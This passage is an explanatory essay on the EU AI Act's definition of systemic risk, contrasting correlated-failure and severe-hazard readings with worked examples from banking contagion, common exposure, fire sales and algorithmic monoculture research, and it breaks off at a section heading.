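# What "systemic risk" means in EU AI law: correlated failure across many users, or severe hazard from the most capable models

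## The AI Act's definition and two ways to read it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. For most products that contain AI, a company's duties depend on what people use the product for, so software for border control carries heavier duties than a chatbot. Chapter V, by contrast, covers general-purpose AI models whatever people use them for. These are the large models on which many companies build products. The chapter adds further duties for models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

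Economists used the phrase "systemic risk" for breakdowns that run through a whole financial system long before the Act gave it a separate definition. Readers can interpret the Act's definition in two ways, and some events count as systemic risks under only one of them.

### Models, providers and the value chain

A general-purpose AI model is a model that can competently do many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Large generative models, which produce text, audio, images or video, are the typical example. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines gives the rule of thumb that a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from a text prompt. The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model needs further components,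 such as a user interface, to become what the Act calls an AI system.

The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or free of charge. A company in California becomes a provider as soon as it offers its model to European customers, whether as a download or as an online service. Companies that adapt someone else's model are mostly not providers. The European Commission interprets the term to include them only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

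The value chain runs from the provider, through the firms that build on the model, to the people who use their products or are affected by them. Suppose a software firm in Lyon uses a provider's language model to build a tool that answers questions about companies' finances. The Act calls the Lyon firm a downstream provider. Manufacturers subscribe to the tool and place or cancel orders based partly on its answers, so their suppliers gain or lose business. An error in the model can pass down the whole chain, and the manufacturers may not even know whose model produced it. The Act requires the provider to give downstream providers documentation on what the model can and cannot do, but a downstream provider cannot learn from it how many other firms depend on the same model.

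### The wording of Article 3

The three relevant definitions are all in Article 3. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of July 2026, did not change them. Its only changes to Article 3 were to revise the definition of a safety component and add two definitions about company size.

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of ..." and the severity of that harm. It gives no formula for combining the two and does not specify whether to assess harm to one person, to one firm or to everybody together.

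The European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, point 64, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". An unchanged model can therefore meet this threshold one year and fall below it the next because competitors have released better models.

Article 3(65) then defines systemic risk, in a single long sentence with several parts:

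- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". How strictly to take "specific to" is a dispute of its own.
- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, meaning how many businesses and end users they have. Alternatively, it can come from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on any of five things: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
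- It must be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the spread in the last of these parts as "vertical". Harm passes from a model into the services and applications that run on it, while on a social network it passes sideways from user to user.

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the provider of a model with high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the same notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, to report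 serious incidents, and to keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

### Two readings

On the correlated-failure reading, a risk is systemic when many parts of a system fail together or pass failure on to one another. The system is all the firms, public bodies and people who rely on AI models. How much a model matters depends on how many of them rely on it and for which decisions. A mediocre model used in thousands of products may therefore matter more than a highly capable one with few customers. This reading draws on the words "reach" and "propagated at scale across the value chain" in Article 3(65).

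Hacker and colleagues describe two forms of correlated failure. A single popular model can spread one fault across many sectors. In their example, a systematic bias in a leading language model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Several models can also fail together when institutions deploy models with similar training data or designs. Hacker and colleagues object that a definition based only on the advanced capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research on systemic risk in fields such as finance, where scholars study how components interact.

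The severe-hazard reading is based on different words, "high-impact capabilities" and "most advanced". On this reading, a risk is systemic when the capabilities of one very advanced model could cause society-wide harm. "Systemic" describes the size of the harm, however it comes about. The model need not be widely used, and a single user may be enough. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from when the Code of Practice was still in draft, gives two examples of this kind of risk: a model that lowers the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, and difficulty controlling models that act autonomously.

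The Commission's explanatory pages contain support for both readings. The same questions and answers first describe systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced" models, or from other models with an equivalent impact. They then add that models below the state of the art may also pose such risks, for instance through their reach or through scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the models that could pose systemic risks as powerful ones "that are widely used", combining capability with wide use. These pages do not settle the matter in law, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

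### The attack case and the shared-failure case

Many conceivable risks are systemic on either reading. If a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) had a hidden weakness that let criminals take over every product containing it, the harm would be both severe and shared by many users. The next two examples are invented, and each has only one of these features, to show where the readings differ.

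In the attack case, a small group uses a frontier model to disable a power grid, which its members could not have done without the model. The model helps them find weaknesses in the control software and plan the intrusion, and a region loses electricity for days. The case involves only one model, one provider and one group of malicious users, and other customers' use of the model is unaffected.

This is a very clear example of systemic risk on the severe-hazard reading, but it fits the correlated-failure reading less well. The blackout spreads from the grid to hospitals, banks and railways because they all need electricity. The number of firms using the AI model makes no difference, and the outcome would be the same if the group had the only copy. Someone who reads "systemic" as correlated failure would place the systemic risk in the grid and treat the model as the trigger, as a storm might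 have been.

In the shared-failure case, several hundred firms act on the same wrong output in the same week. Suppose they are the manufacturers from the example above, and they ask their AI tools whether a certain supplier is solvent. The tools wrongly answer that it is close to bankruptcy, and the manufacturers cancel their orders. The mistake is a nuisance to each manufacturer, but it puts the supplier out of business, even though it was financially sound at the start of the week. The firms that depended on the supplier's purchases fail next. This harm involves no attack, and the task requires no unusual capability.

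Suppose 300 firms each have a 1 in 100 chance of acting on a wrong answer in any given week. If their errors are independent, an average week brings three errors, and the chance that all 300 firms err in the same week is 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰. If every error instead comes from one common fault, no firm errs in 99 weeks out of 100, and all 300 err in the remaining week. The average is still three errors a week, and each firm faces the same probability and the same loss as before. An assessor who applies Article 3(2) firm by firm will therefore find no difference between the two situations. The assessor will find one only by treating the joint failure as the harm and assessing its probability and severity.

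The case comes in three variants:

- (i) All the firms use one frontier model.
- (ii) All the firms use one older, cheaper model.
- (iii) The firms use models from different providers that share a flaw, for instance because the providers trained on the same faulty data.

The variants are identical from the supplier's point of view, and on the correlated-failure reading all of them are systemic. On the severe-hazard reading, they differ. In variant (i), the firms rely on one of the most advanced models, so its provider already has duties under Article 55. But it has those duties because of the model's most dangerous capabilities, and a wrong answer about a supplier's solvency is not that kind of hazard. The model in variant (ii) has no frontier capabilities, so on this reading it is not systemic, however many firms depend on it.

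Hacker and colleagues think that dropping such models is a mistake in principle, because less advanced models can create systemic risks too. They point to existing harm from people using image models well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures of others, and from ageing AI in banks that keeps producing failures. These examples show that modest models can do serious damage, but they are weaker evidence for variant (ii), where the damage comes from many firms making the same mistake at once.

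Variant (iii) has a further difficulty because no single model is to blame. Each provider examining its own product would find an ordinary error with a limited effect, since its customers are only some of the several hundred. The event is as large as it is because the models overlap.

### What the choice decides

The choice of reading determines which models the extra duties cover. If systemic risk means severe hazard, the list is short and depends on capability. The European Commission wrote in its questions and answers that a handful of companies were developing such models at the time. If systemic risk means correlated failure, the list should depend on adoption. It could include the old, cheap model of variant (ii) and leave out a highly capable one that hardly anyone uses. The choice also affects providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence. They can be exempt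 from several documentation duties, but they lose the exemption if the model is classed as having systemic risk.

The two readings also call for different tests. To test for the attack case, an evaluator needs only the model, and can try before release to make it plan an intrusion into a control system. To test for the shared-failure case, the evaluator also needs to know how many firms rely on the model, what decisions it helps them make, and whether it makes errors on the same questions as rival models. Much of that information does not exist until the model has been on the market for a while, and then the downstream firms hold most of it.

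Finally, somebody has to act on the results. In the attack case, the provider can train the model to refuse such requests or restrict who gets access to it. In variants (i) and (ii), one company can likewise correct the fault at its source, which benefits every firm further down the value chain. In variant (iii), each provider can repair its own model but cannot tell from its own tests that the others have the same flaw. Somebody would have to compare the models, or the firms that buy them would have to spread their purchases with that danger in mind.

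## Systemic risk in finance: interconnection and common exposure

Bank supervisors have long dealt with firms that look sound individually but fail together. Economists describe two main ways this happens. In contagion, failure spreads from one institution to another through a direct link, such as an unpaid debt. In common exposure, many institutions depend on the same asset, supplier or model, so one fault hits all of them at once. Financial definitions of systemic risk differ in how fully they cover each, and an influential early one covers only contagion.

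### Definitions since 1990

That definition grew out of a question about payments. Banks that trade with each other all day can save work by netting, which means offsetting their mutual debts and paying only the difference. If one bank owes another 100 and the other owes it 90, a single payment of 10 settles both debts. A committee of central bankers under Alexandre Lamfalussy, the head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), examined whether netting makes banking safer. The BIS's *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), or Lamfalussy Report, defines systemic risk as the risk that one institution's illiquidity or failure, and its resulting inability to pay its debts on time, will lead to the illiquidity or failure of others.

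On this definition, one institution always fails first, and the others fail because it did not pay. The committee found that netting among many banks could in certain cases cut the value of their payments by 80% or more. Netting also reduced what each bank stood to lose, provided that courts upheld the arrangement. But it concentrated risk in the central body that stood between the banks, and some schemes would share a defaulter's losses among all members, including banks that had never dealt with the defaulter. The committee concluded that a scheme can shrink banks' exposures and still make it more likely that one failure will damage the rest.

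Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, use a broader definition: the risk that an entire system breaks down, rather than single parts of it, as shown by correlation among most or all of the parts. Under this definition, one bank's failure need not cause the next. Kaufman and Scott find three concepts in the earlier literature: a shock so large that it hits most of the economy almost simultaneously, a chain reaction of defaults, and a "common shock", in which trouble at one bank casts doubt on every bank with similar exposures.

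Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, objects that existing definitions are inconsistent about both the trigger and the consequences. One defines systemic risk by successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Hacker and colleagues credit this definition to Schwarcz, but he quotes it from Kaufman as an example of the inconsistency. His own working definition also starts with a shock that sets off a chain of failures or significant losses, but it requires that capital become more expensive or harder to obtain. A string of hedge-fund failures that leaves companies able to borrow as before would not count. Schwarcz also extends the idea from banks to markets, because companies increasingly raise money by selling securities instead of borrowing from banks. He distinguishes systemic risk from "systematic" risk, the ordinary market swings that investors cannot avoid by diversifying.

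Even after the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF (2010) noted that there was still no single definition of systemic risk. It chose one based on interconnectedness, in which one institution's failure causes large losses at others. *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, written six years after Kaufman and Scott's article, describes the term as no less vague than before.

The EU's legal definition of systemic risk avoids the dispute by not specifying a mechanism. Article 2(c) of the regulation that created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system as a whole, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have serious negative consequences for the real economy and the internal market (European Union, 2010). A chain of defaults can qualify, and so can a collapse in the price of an asset that every bank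 holds. The amended text, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2017)538*, mentions harm to the economies of individual member states and recognises that any type of financial intermediary, market or infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree.

Article 2(c) of the ESRB Regulation and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk both require serious consequences. But the ESRB Regulation also specifies the system at risk, the financial system, which Article 2(b) of the consolidated text defines as all financial institutions, markets, products and market infrastructures. Article 3(65) of the AI Act mentions the Union market and the value chain but doesn't define a system that the risk threatens.

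### Contagion through unpaid debts

Suppose bank B has assets of 100: loans of 90 to households and firms, and a loan of 10 to bank A. B owes its own creditors 95, so its equity, the owners' cushion against losses, is 5. Bank A fails, and B recovers only 40% of its loan. B's loss of 6 is more than its equity, leaving it with assets of 94 against debts of 95. B is now insolvent, although its loans to households and firms are as good as before.

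Whether the chain continues depends on how much value B's failure destroys. If an administrator can sell B's assets for the full 94, B's creditors receive about 99% of what it owes them. Bank C, which has also lent B 10 and has equity of 5, loses about 0.1 and survives. C fails only if it recovers less than half of its loan, for instance because a hurried sale lowers the price of B's assets.

Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe, in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001), showed how to solve this problem for any number of banks that owe each other money. Each bank pays either everything it owes or, if it cannot, everything it has:

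xᵢ = min(dᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼᵢxⱼ)

Here xᵢ is what bank i pays, dᵢ is what it owes in total, and eᵢ is the value of its assets outside the network. The last term adds up what bank i receives from other banks, where sⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts owed to bank i. In the example, A owes 10 but has only 4, so it pays 4. B has 90 from outside and receives 4 from A, so it pays 94 of the 95 it owes. The equations have to hold for all banks at once, because what each can pay depends on what the others pay. Under mild conditions, only one set of payments satisfies the equations. In this basic model, a bank's failure destroys no value, so the network distributes the original loss without adding to it.

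More links can make the network either safer or more dangerous. If ten banks had each lent A 1 instead of B lending it 10, each would have lost 0.6 and all would have survived. But if A owed 100, borrowed equally from ten banks of B's size, each would lose 6 at the same recovery rate and fail, whereas a single large lender would have taken the whole loss itself. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi found more generally in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) that dense connections help the system absorb small shocks but spread the damage when a shock exceeds a certain size.

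Long chains of defaults seem to have been rare, at least in the United States. When Continental Illinois, the country's seventh-largest bank, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks held deposits with it or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer protected all its creditors. Kaufman and Scott report congressional staff calculations that, without this protection, 27 banks would have lost more than their capital if creditors had lost 60% of what they were owed, as in the example above. None would have if creditors had lost 10%, which was more than twice the actual loss. Kaufman and Scott also cite a simulation by Craig Furfine that used banks' actual exposures to each other in early 1998. With a loss rate of 40%, the failure of the largest borrower in the market for short-term loans between banks caused two to six other banks to fail, which together held less than 1% of all bank assets.

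In both calculations, losses spread only through debts. Neither includes panicking depositors or falling prices, and historians disagree about how much these mattered in the Great Depression, the worst American banking crisis. Schwarcz notes that Gary Richardson attributed between a third and a half of the period's bank failures to contagion and a shortage of cash that passed from bank to bank, while Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason argued that most of the banks failed because of their own weaknesses.

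### Common exposure

Banks can also fail together without owing each other anything. Suppose ten banks each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year. In one case each bank holds a different, unrelated asset, and in the other they all hold the same one.

| Failures in the year | Ten independent assets | One shared asset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 90% |
| Exactly one | 38.7% | 0% |
| Two to nine | 26.4% | 0% |
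| All ten | One in ten billion | 10% |
| Expected number | 1 | 1 |

The expected number of failures is the same in both columns, as it was for the 300 firms in the previous section. But the expected damage is higher with a shared asset if damage grows faster than the number of failures. When one bank fails, the other nine can take over its customers, but when all ten fail, no bank is left to lend. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of failures, so that one failure does 1 unit of damage, two do 4 and ten do 100. The expected damage is then 1.9 units with independent assets and 10 with a shared one.

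Most real groups of banks lie between these extremes. If n banks each fail with probability p, and the failures of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The term in square brackets is the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance. At a correlation of 0.2, it is 2.8 for ten banks and almost 61 for 300. A correlation that looks modest between two banks can therefore account for most of the variance in a large group.

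Common exposure can harm even banks that do not hold the faulty asset. When a bank fails, its competitors' creditors do not know which of them made the same investments, and finding out takes time and money. According to Kaufman and Scott, creditors therefore withdraw first and investigate later. Schwarcz notes that a bank's cash reserves are often below 5% of its deposits, so such a run can cause a bank to fail even if it could have repaid everyone over time. The first failure can spread this way without a direct financial link between the banks, because it gives creditors a reason to look for others that resemble the failed one.

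Kaufman and Scott conclude that common shocks of this kind are more frequent than chain reactions. In the United States, clusters of bank failures almost always followed a regional or national downturn or the collapse of an asset bubble, especially in real estate. Trouble spread almost exclusively to banks with similar investments, and the share prices of sound banks usually recovered within a day or two. This evidence, all from before 2008, suggests that a supervisor who looks only at who owes money to whom will miss the more common cause of joint failure.

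### Fire sales

A fall in the price of a shared asset does the most damage when its owners have borrowed heavily to buy it. A bank with assets of 100 and equity of 5 has leverage (assets divided by equity) of 20. If its assets lose 2% of their value, it has assets of 98 but still owes 95, so its equity falls to 3 and its leverage rises to almost 33. To return to leverage of 20, it can keep assets of only 60, so it must sell 38 and use the money to repay debt.

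A loss of 2 has led to sales of 38. In general, a bank that wants to keep its leverage at λ must sell λ − 1 times what it has lost, in this case 19 × 2. At a leverage of ten, the same loss would have led to sales of 18.

If ten such banks hold the same bonds, they put 380 on the market when the usual buyers, other banks, are selling too. If this pushes the price down by a further 1%, each bank loses 0.6 on the 60 it has kept and has to sell 11.4 more. This can happen even if the banks have lent each other nothing, because the losses spread through the price. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the ESRB's scientific advisers, therefore distinguishes common exposures with interconnectedness from those without it.

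The Federal Reserve feared a fire sale of this sort in 1998. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, had spread its investments widely, but after Russia defaulted on its bonds that August, the fund lost hundreds of millions of dollars and came close to default. William McDonough, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress, in remarks quoted by Schwarcz, that the fund's trading partners would have lost little if they could have closed out their contracts at existing prices. But, he said, many firms would have rushed to close out hundreds of billions of dollars of contracts at once, moving prices sharply against all of them. The Federal Reserve therefore brokered a settlement of the fund's debts, so nobody knows how far the losses would have spread.

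### Prudent firms in a fragile system

After a loss, each bank in the fire-sale example sold assets to reduce its debt, as a cautious manager or supervisor would ask it to do. The sales were harmful only because the other banks were selling too.

Diversification can have the same effect. The ten banks again each have assets of 100 and equity of 5, and each of the ten unrelated assets has a 10% chance of losing a fifth of its value during the year. A bank that puts everything into one asset fails if that asset falls, because it loses 20. If every bank instead spreads its money equally over all ten assets, each asset that falls costs each bank 2, so a bank fails only if three or more assets fall, which has a probability of 7%.

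Diversification has made each bank safer and reduced the expected number of failures from 1 to 0.7. But all ten banks now hold the same portfolio, so if one fails, they all fail. The chance of the entire banking system failing has risen from one in ten billion to 7%. A supervisor who assessed each bank separately would see that all ten had become safer but miss this increase in systemic risk.

Schwarcz explains the underlying incentive as a tragedy of the commons, in which each farmer grazes too many animals on a shared pasture because the others bear most of the damage. A bank that takes more risk keeps the profit, but other firms and the public bear part of the loss if the system fails, so no bank acting alone has enough reason to limit its risk.

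Before 2008, financial supervision was mostly microprudential. It concentrated on the soundness of each institution, for example whether a bank had enough capital to cover its own likely losses. According to the CFA Institute, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner were among those in the United States who pointed out this focus on individual institutions after the crisis. Macroprudential supervision concerns the stability of the whole system, including which losses the banks would share, what they would all sell in response, and who would be left to buy. Central bankers had been using the word "macroprudential" since the late 1970s, when rapid growth in international lending worried them.

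After the crisis, an expert group led by Jacques de Larosière recommended EU reforms. According to EU Monitor, the EU then built a two-pillar system in which three supervisory authorities coordinate microprudential supervision and the ESRB is responsible for macroprudential oversight. EUR-Lex's *European Systemic Risk Board* describes the board's task as helping to prevent or mitigate systemic risks in all or part of the EU, regardless of their origin. One macroprudential tool requires banks to build up extra capital during credit booms so that they can absorb losses in a downturn without selling assets.

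Kaufman and Scott argued against relying on supervisors. In their view, banks and their creditors protect themselves reasonably well by limiting what they lend to any one bank and watching its condition, unless they expect the government to rescue them. They cited American savings-and-loan associations, whose combined shortfall was about $25 billion in 1983. Government-insured depositors had no reason to withdraw their money, supervisors delayed closing insolvent institutions, and by 1995 the cost to taxpayers had reached about $160 billion.

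The 2008 crisis counts against part of this argument. The insurance group AIG had obligations to many financial firms, but even its trading partners could not see most of these obligations, as Cecchetti and colleagues recall in a shorter version of their report. The trading partners therefore could not limit the danger, and they hurried to close their positions when AIG got into difficulty. The crisis does not undermine Kaufman and Scott's warning that creditors become careless when they expect a rescue. The Lamfalussy committee had voiced the same worry about central banks.

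### Which banks count as systemically important

Supervisors need a way to decide which banks deserve additional attention. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, scores the largest ones in five categories of equal weight:

- **Size:** the total of the bank's loans, investments and other exposures. The failure of a larger bank leaves bigger losses for others to absorb.
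- **Interconnectedness:** what the bank owes to other financial institutions and what they owe to it. Contagion runs through these debts.
- **Substitutability:** how easily customers could find another firm to provide the bank's services, such as processing payments or holding securities.
- **Complexity:** for example, the volume of its derivatives and of assets that are hard to value, which make a failed bank slow and expensive to wind up.
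- **Cross-border activity:** the bank's claims and debts abroad, which carry losses into other countries and oblige several governments to cooperate.

Banks with high scores must hold more capital. The score is meant to reflect how much damage a bank's failure would do to everyone else. Other rules address how likely the bank is to fail.

Size and severity also matter in finance. According to figures that Kaufman and Scott cite, 11% of American banks failed in 1931, but these banks held only 1% of deposits, so the number of failures alone exaggerates the harm. Schwarcz likewise thinks that Long-Term Capital Management was dangerous because of the size of its exposure to other institutions, not because of its legal status as a hedge fund. He adds that several smaller funds with the same strategy can together be as dangerous as one large fund.

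Systemic risk in finance differs from the severe-hazard reading of the AI Act in emphasis and mechanism. In finance, size matters because it increases the loss that a failing institution passes on, and four of the five categories concern how others depend on the bank or how hard its failure would be to contain. On the severe-hazard reading, the harm comes directly from what the model can do.

None of the five categories measures whether a bank holds the same assets as its competitors, so a hundred small banks with identical portfolios could all receive low scores. Supervisors use other methods to detect this risk, such as stress tests that apply the same hypothetical recession to many banks. Lists of important institutions address contagion better than common exposure, and a list of important AI models would have the same weakness.

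### Where the comparison with AI stops

Contagion in the strict sense hardly applies to AI. Using the same model does not make firms owe each other money or link their balance sheets. In the shared-failure case, a wrong answer to one manufacturer does not make another manufacturer's tool less reliable. The supplier's failure does cause other firms to fail, but through lost orders, a link that existed before anyone used AI. The closest equivalent is a chain of AI systems in which one takes another's output as its input, so that an early error reaches the later systems.

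Common exposure carries over to AI more directly. Several hundred firms that rely on one model are in a similar position to ten banks that hold one asset, and the argument about shared algorithms starts from this similarity. The AI value chain also resembles what Cecchetti and colleagues call a hub-and-spoke network, in which many small institutions are linked to one large one but not to each other. If the hub gets into trouble, so do all the spokes. Software has already failed in this way. Cecchetti and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 (they give the year as 2025), which disabled millions of Windows computers that people had to repair by hand.

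Fire sales have a counterpart in AI only where a model's users affect each other. The manufacturers in the shared-failure case do, because they all cancel orders with the same supplier, which could have survived any single cancellation. But if 300 hospitals share a model that leaves out allergies when it summarises patients' notes, each hospital harms its own patients, and the harm at one does not worsen the harm at another. In banking, ten simultaneous failures can generally be expected to do more than ten times the damage of one, because nobody is left to lend. Anyone who calls a shared AI error systemic has to find such a reason in each case. There might be one in the hospital example if all the hospitals had to stop using the model on the same day and had no staff to replace it.

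Kaufman and Scott describe creditors who withdraw first and investigate later. Similarly, if a flaw in a model comes to light at one firm, other firms could suspend the same model before they know whether the flaw affects them, even if the model had worked well for them.

Reliance on an AI model is also harder to measure than lending between banks. Supervisors can use the amounts and due dates of interbank loans, along with each bank's equity, to calculate which banks would fail if a given bank did. A firm's reliance on an AI model has no comparable figure. Cecchetti and colleagues note that tables of interbank loans would poorly capture a simultaneous failure of many firms that use the same model.

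Hacker and colleagues think finance is too narrow a guide for a different reason. They argue that financial markets operate within fairly well-defined rules on capital, while AI consists of opaque components with feedback between them, so the study of AI should draw on the theory of complex systems more generally. To find out whether failures spread further in AI than in finance, researchers would need a counterpart to the table of interbank loans that shows which firms depend on which models and what they could use instead.

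## Algorithmic monoculture: the argument that shared models fail together

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same components. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. The opposite is polyculture, in which each decision-maker uses its own method.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, distinguish three harms that monoculture might do. First, an unexpected change in conditions can make all users go wrong at once. Second, particular people can be shut out everywhere because the shared algorithm rates them poorly. Third, the average quality of decisions can fall even under normal conditions. The first harm is the closest to the common exposures that worry bank supervisors. The paper concentrates on the third,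 because people tend to assume that a more accurate algorithm must improve decisions when conditions are normal.

### How a more accurate tool can make hiring worse

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, that neither can observe. A firm can ask its own human evaluator to rank the candidates, or it can buy a ranking from a vendor whose algorithm gives every customer the same list. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but the evaluators' errors are independent. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan measure welfare as the total value of the people hired, so it reflects the firms' interests but not the candidates'.

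Their theorem rests on assumptions about how errors in rankings behave:

- A more accurate ranking gives a better first choice on average, even after some candidates have dropped out, and a ranking with enough accuracy approaches the true order.
- When two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is still better, on average, than the second name on the same list.
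- The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would do better if neither used it.

In a small example of this, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. The Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings, divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. Here the factor is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, so an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

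| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

In both columns the firm does better with the algorithm. Both firms therefore use it and get 1.239 each, slightly less than the 1.241 each would get if both used their own evaluators. The loss comes from the second hire, because the second firm has to take the next name on the shared list. If the algorithm has wrongly ranked the best candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas a second firm with its own evaluator would reassess the remaining candidates and might hire her. Both firms miss the best candidate 12.4% of the time with the algorithm and 11.6% of the time with the less accurate evaluators.

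Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a traffic puzzle that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has a long stretch that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, and everyone needs 65 minutes. Then the city builds a very fast link that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid both long ones. Every driver takes it, because even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow stretch takes 40 minutes, which is less than the 45 for a long one. Everyone now needs 80 minutes, but nobody goes back to an old route because that would take 85. Like the new road, the hiring algorithm is optional and each firm has good reason to use it, but both firms were better off before it existed.

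The effect can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, welfare is about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In a case with three firms, each firm's average falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. But they also construct cases in which candidates can be worth less than their wages and sharing the algorithm turns the firms' total gain into a loss. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model of rankings, sharing makes no difference. And if the algorithm is accurate enough, it beats the human evaluators even when both firms use it. The theorem therefore proves that a better shared tool can do harm, but it gives no reason to expect harm in every market.

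### Five employers and one applicant

The average quality of decisions is also a poor guide to what happens to individuals. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If they share one tool, the probability is 20%. Among 100,000 qualified applicants, that is the difference between 32 people being rejected by all five employers and 20,000.

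As with the 300 firms and the ten banks, the average is the same in both cases, at one wrong rejection per applicant. Some applicants also benefit when employers share the tool, since 80% get offers from all five employers, compared with 33% when the errors are independent.

Even partial overlap brings back much of the exclusion. If the employers' judgements coincide for half of the applicants and are independent for the other half, about 10% of qualified applicants are rejected by all five employers. That is half the rate with a single shared tool, but more than 300 times the rate with fully independent judgements.

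### When arbitrary decisions become exclusion

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes exclusion of this kind as the most prominent objection to monoculture. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, gave an influential moral argument for this objection in 2022. They begin by conceding that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They call a decision arbitrary if it does not serve the decision-maker's own ends, as when a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The manager is being foolish, but applicants have no right to an employer who pursues its own interests efficiently. An employer who discriminates by race or breaks a promise about its criteria does wrong applicants, but not because the decision is arbitrary.

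The assessment changes when a whole field uses the same rule. Machine-learning systems can pick up accidental patterns in their training data. If the few graduates of a certain college in the data happened to be bad employees, the system may mark down everyone who went there. An applicant loses one job if a single employer uses such a system, but she may be shut out of a career if the whole industry does. Creel and Hellman argue that the repeated exclusion is wrong, and more seriously so when the tool covers more of the field or the opportunity matters more. Such exclusion needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even a rule that serves each employer's profits may not be sufficiently justified.

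Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. The proposed remedy is for a vendor to keep a set of these models and choose one at random for each decision. Someone whom one model misjudges would then have a chance with the next employer, and accuracy would fall little or not at all.

### Different products with a common base

The worry applies not only to vendors of hiring software but also to foundation models, which are largely the same as what the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models. Five employers might buy recruitment tools from five different companies without knowing that all five tools send applications to the same base model. If that model undervalues applicants with unusual careers, each tool may do the same.

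Different base models can also share a weakness because their developers used overlapping data or similar training methods. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) attribute the "component sharing hypothesis" to Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. Under this hypothesis, shared data and base models make separately deployed systems exclude the same people. Creel and Hellman thought that governments should stop one company's algorithm from dominating a sector, but warned that this might not be enough if its rivals trained on the same data.

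Cohen and colleagues explain how missing data can cause every model to make the same error. Suppose a group of qualified people makes up 0.1% of the population, and a developer trains on 1,000 records drawn at random. The chance that the records include nobody from the group is 37%. In that case, every model trained on them may reject the group's members, because the data contain nothing that distinguishes them from unqualified people. With five separate sets of 1,000 records, the chance that all five lack the group is less than 0.7%.

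Retraining on the same records with different random settings will not solve this problem. Cohen and colleagues show that retraining helps when an error comes from chance events during training, but an error caused by the data requires more data. Variant (iii) of the shared-failure case involves the second kind of error, since several providers have trained on the same faulty data. How often real models err together has to be measured, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the result depends partly on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models.

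### Markets with a fixed number of places

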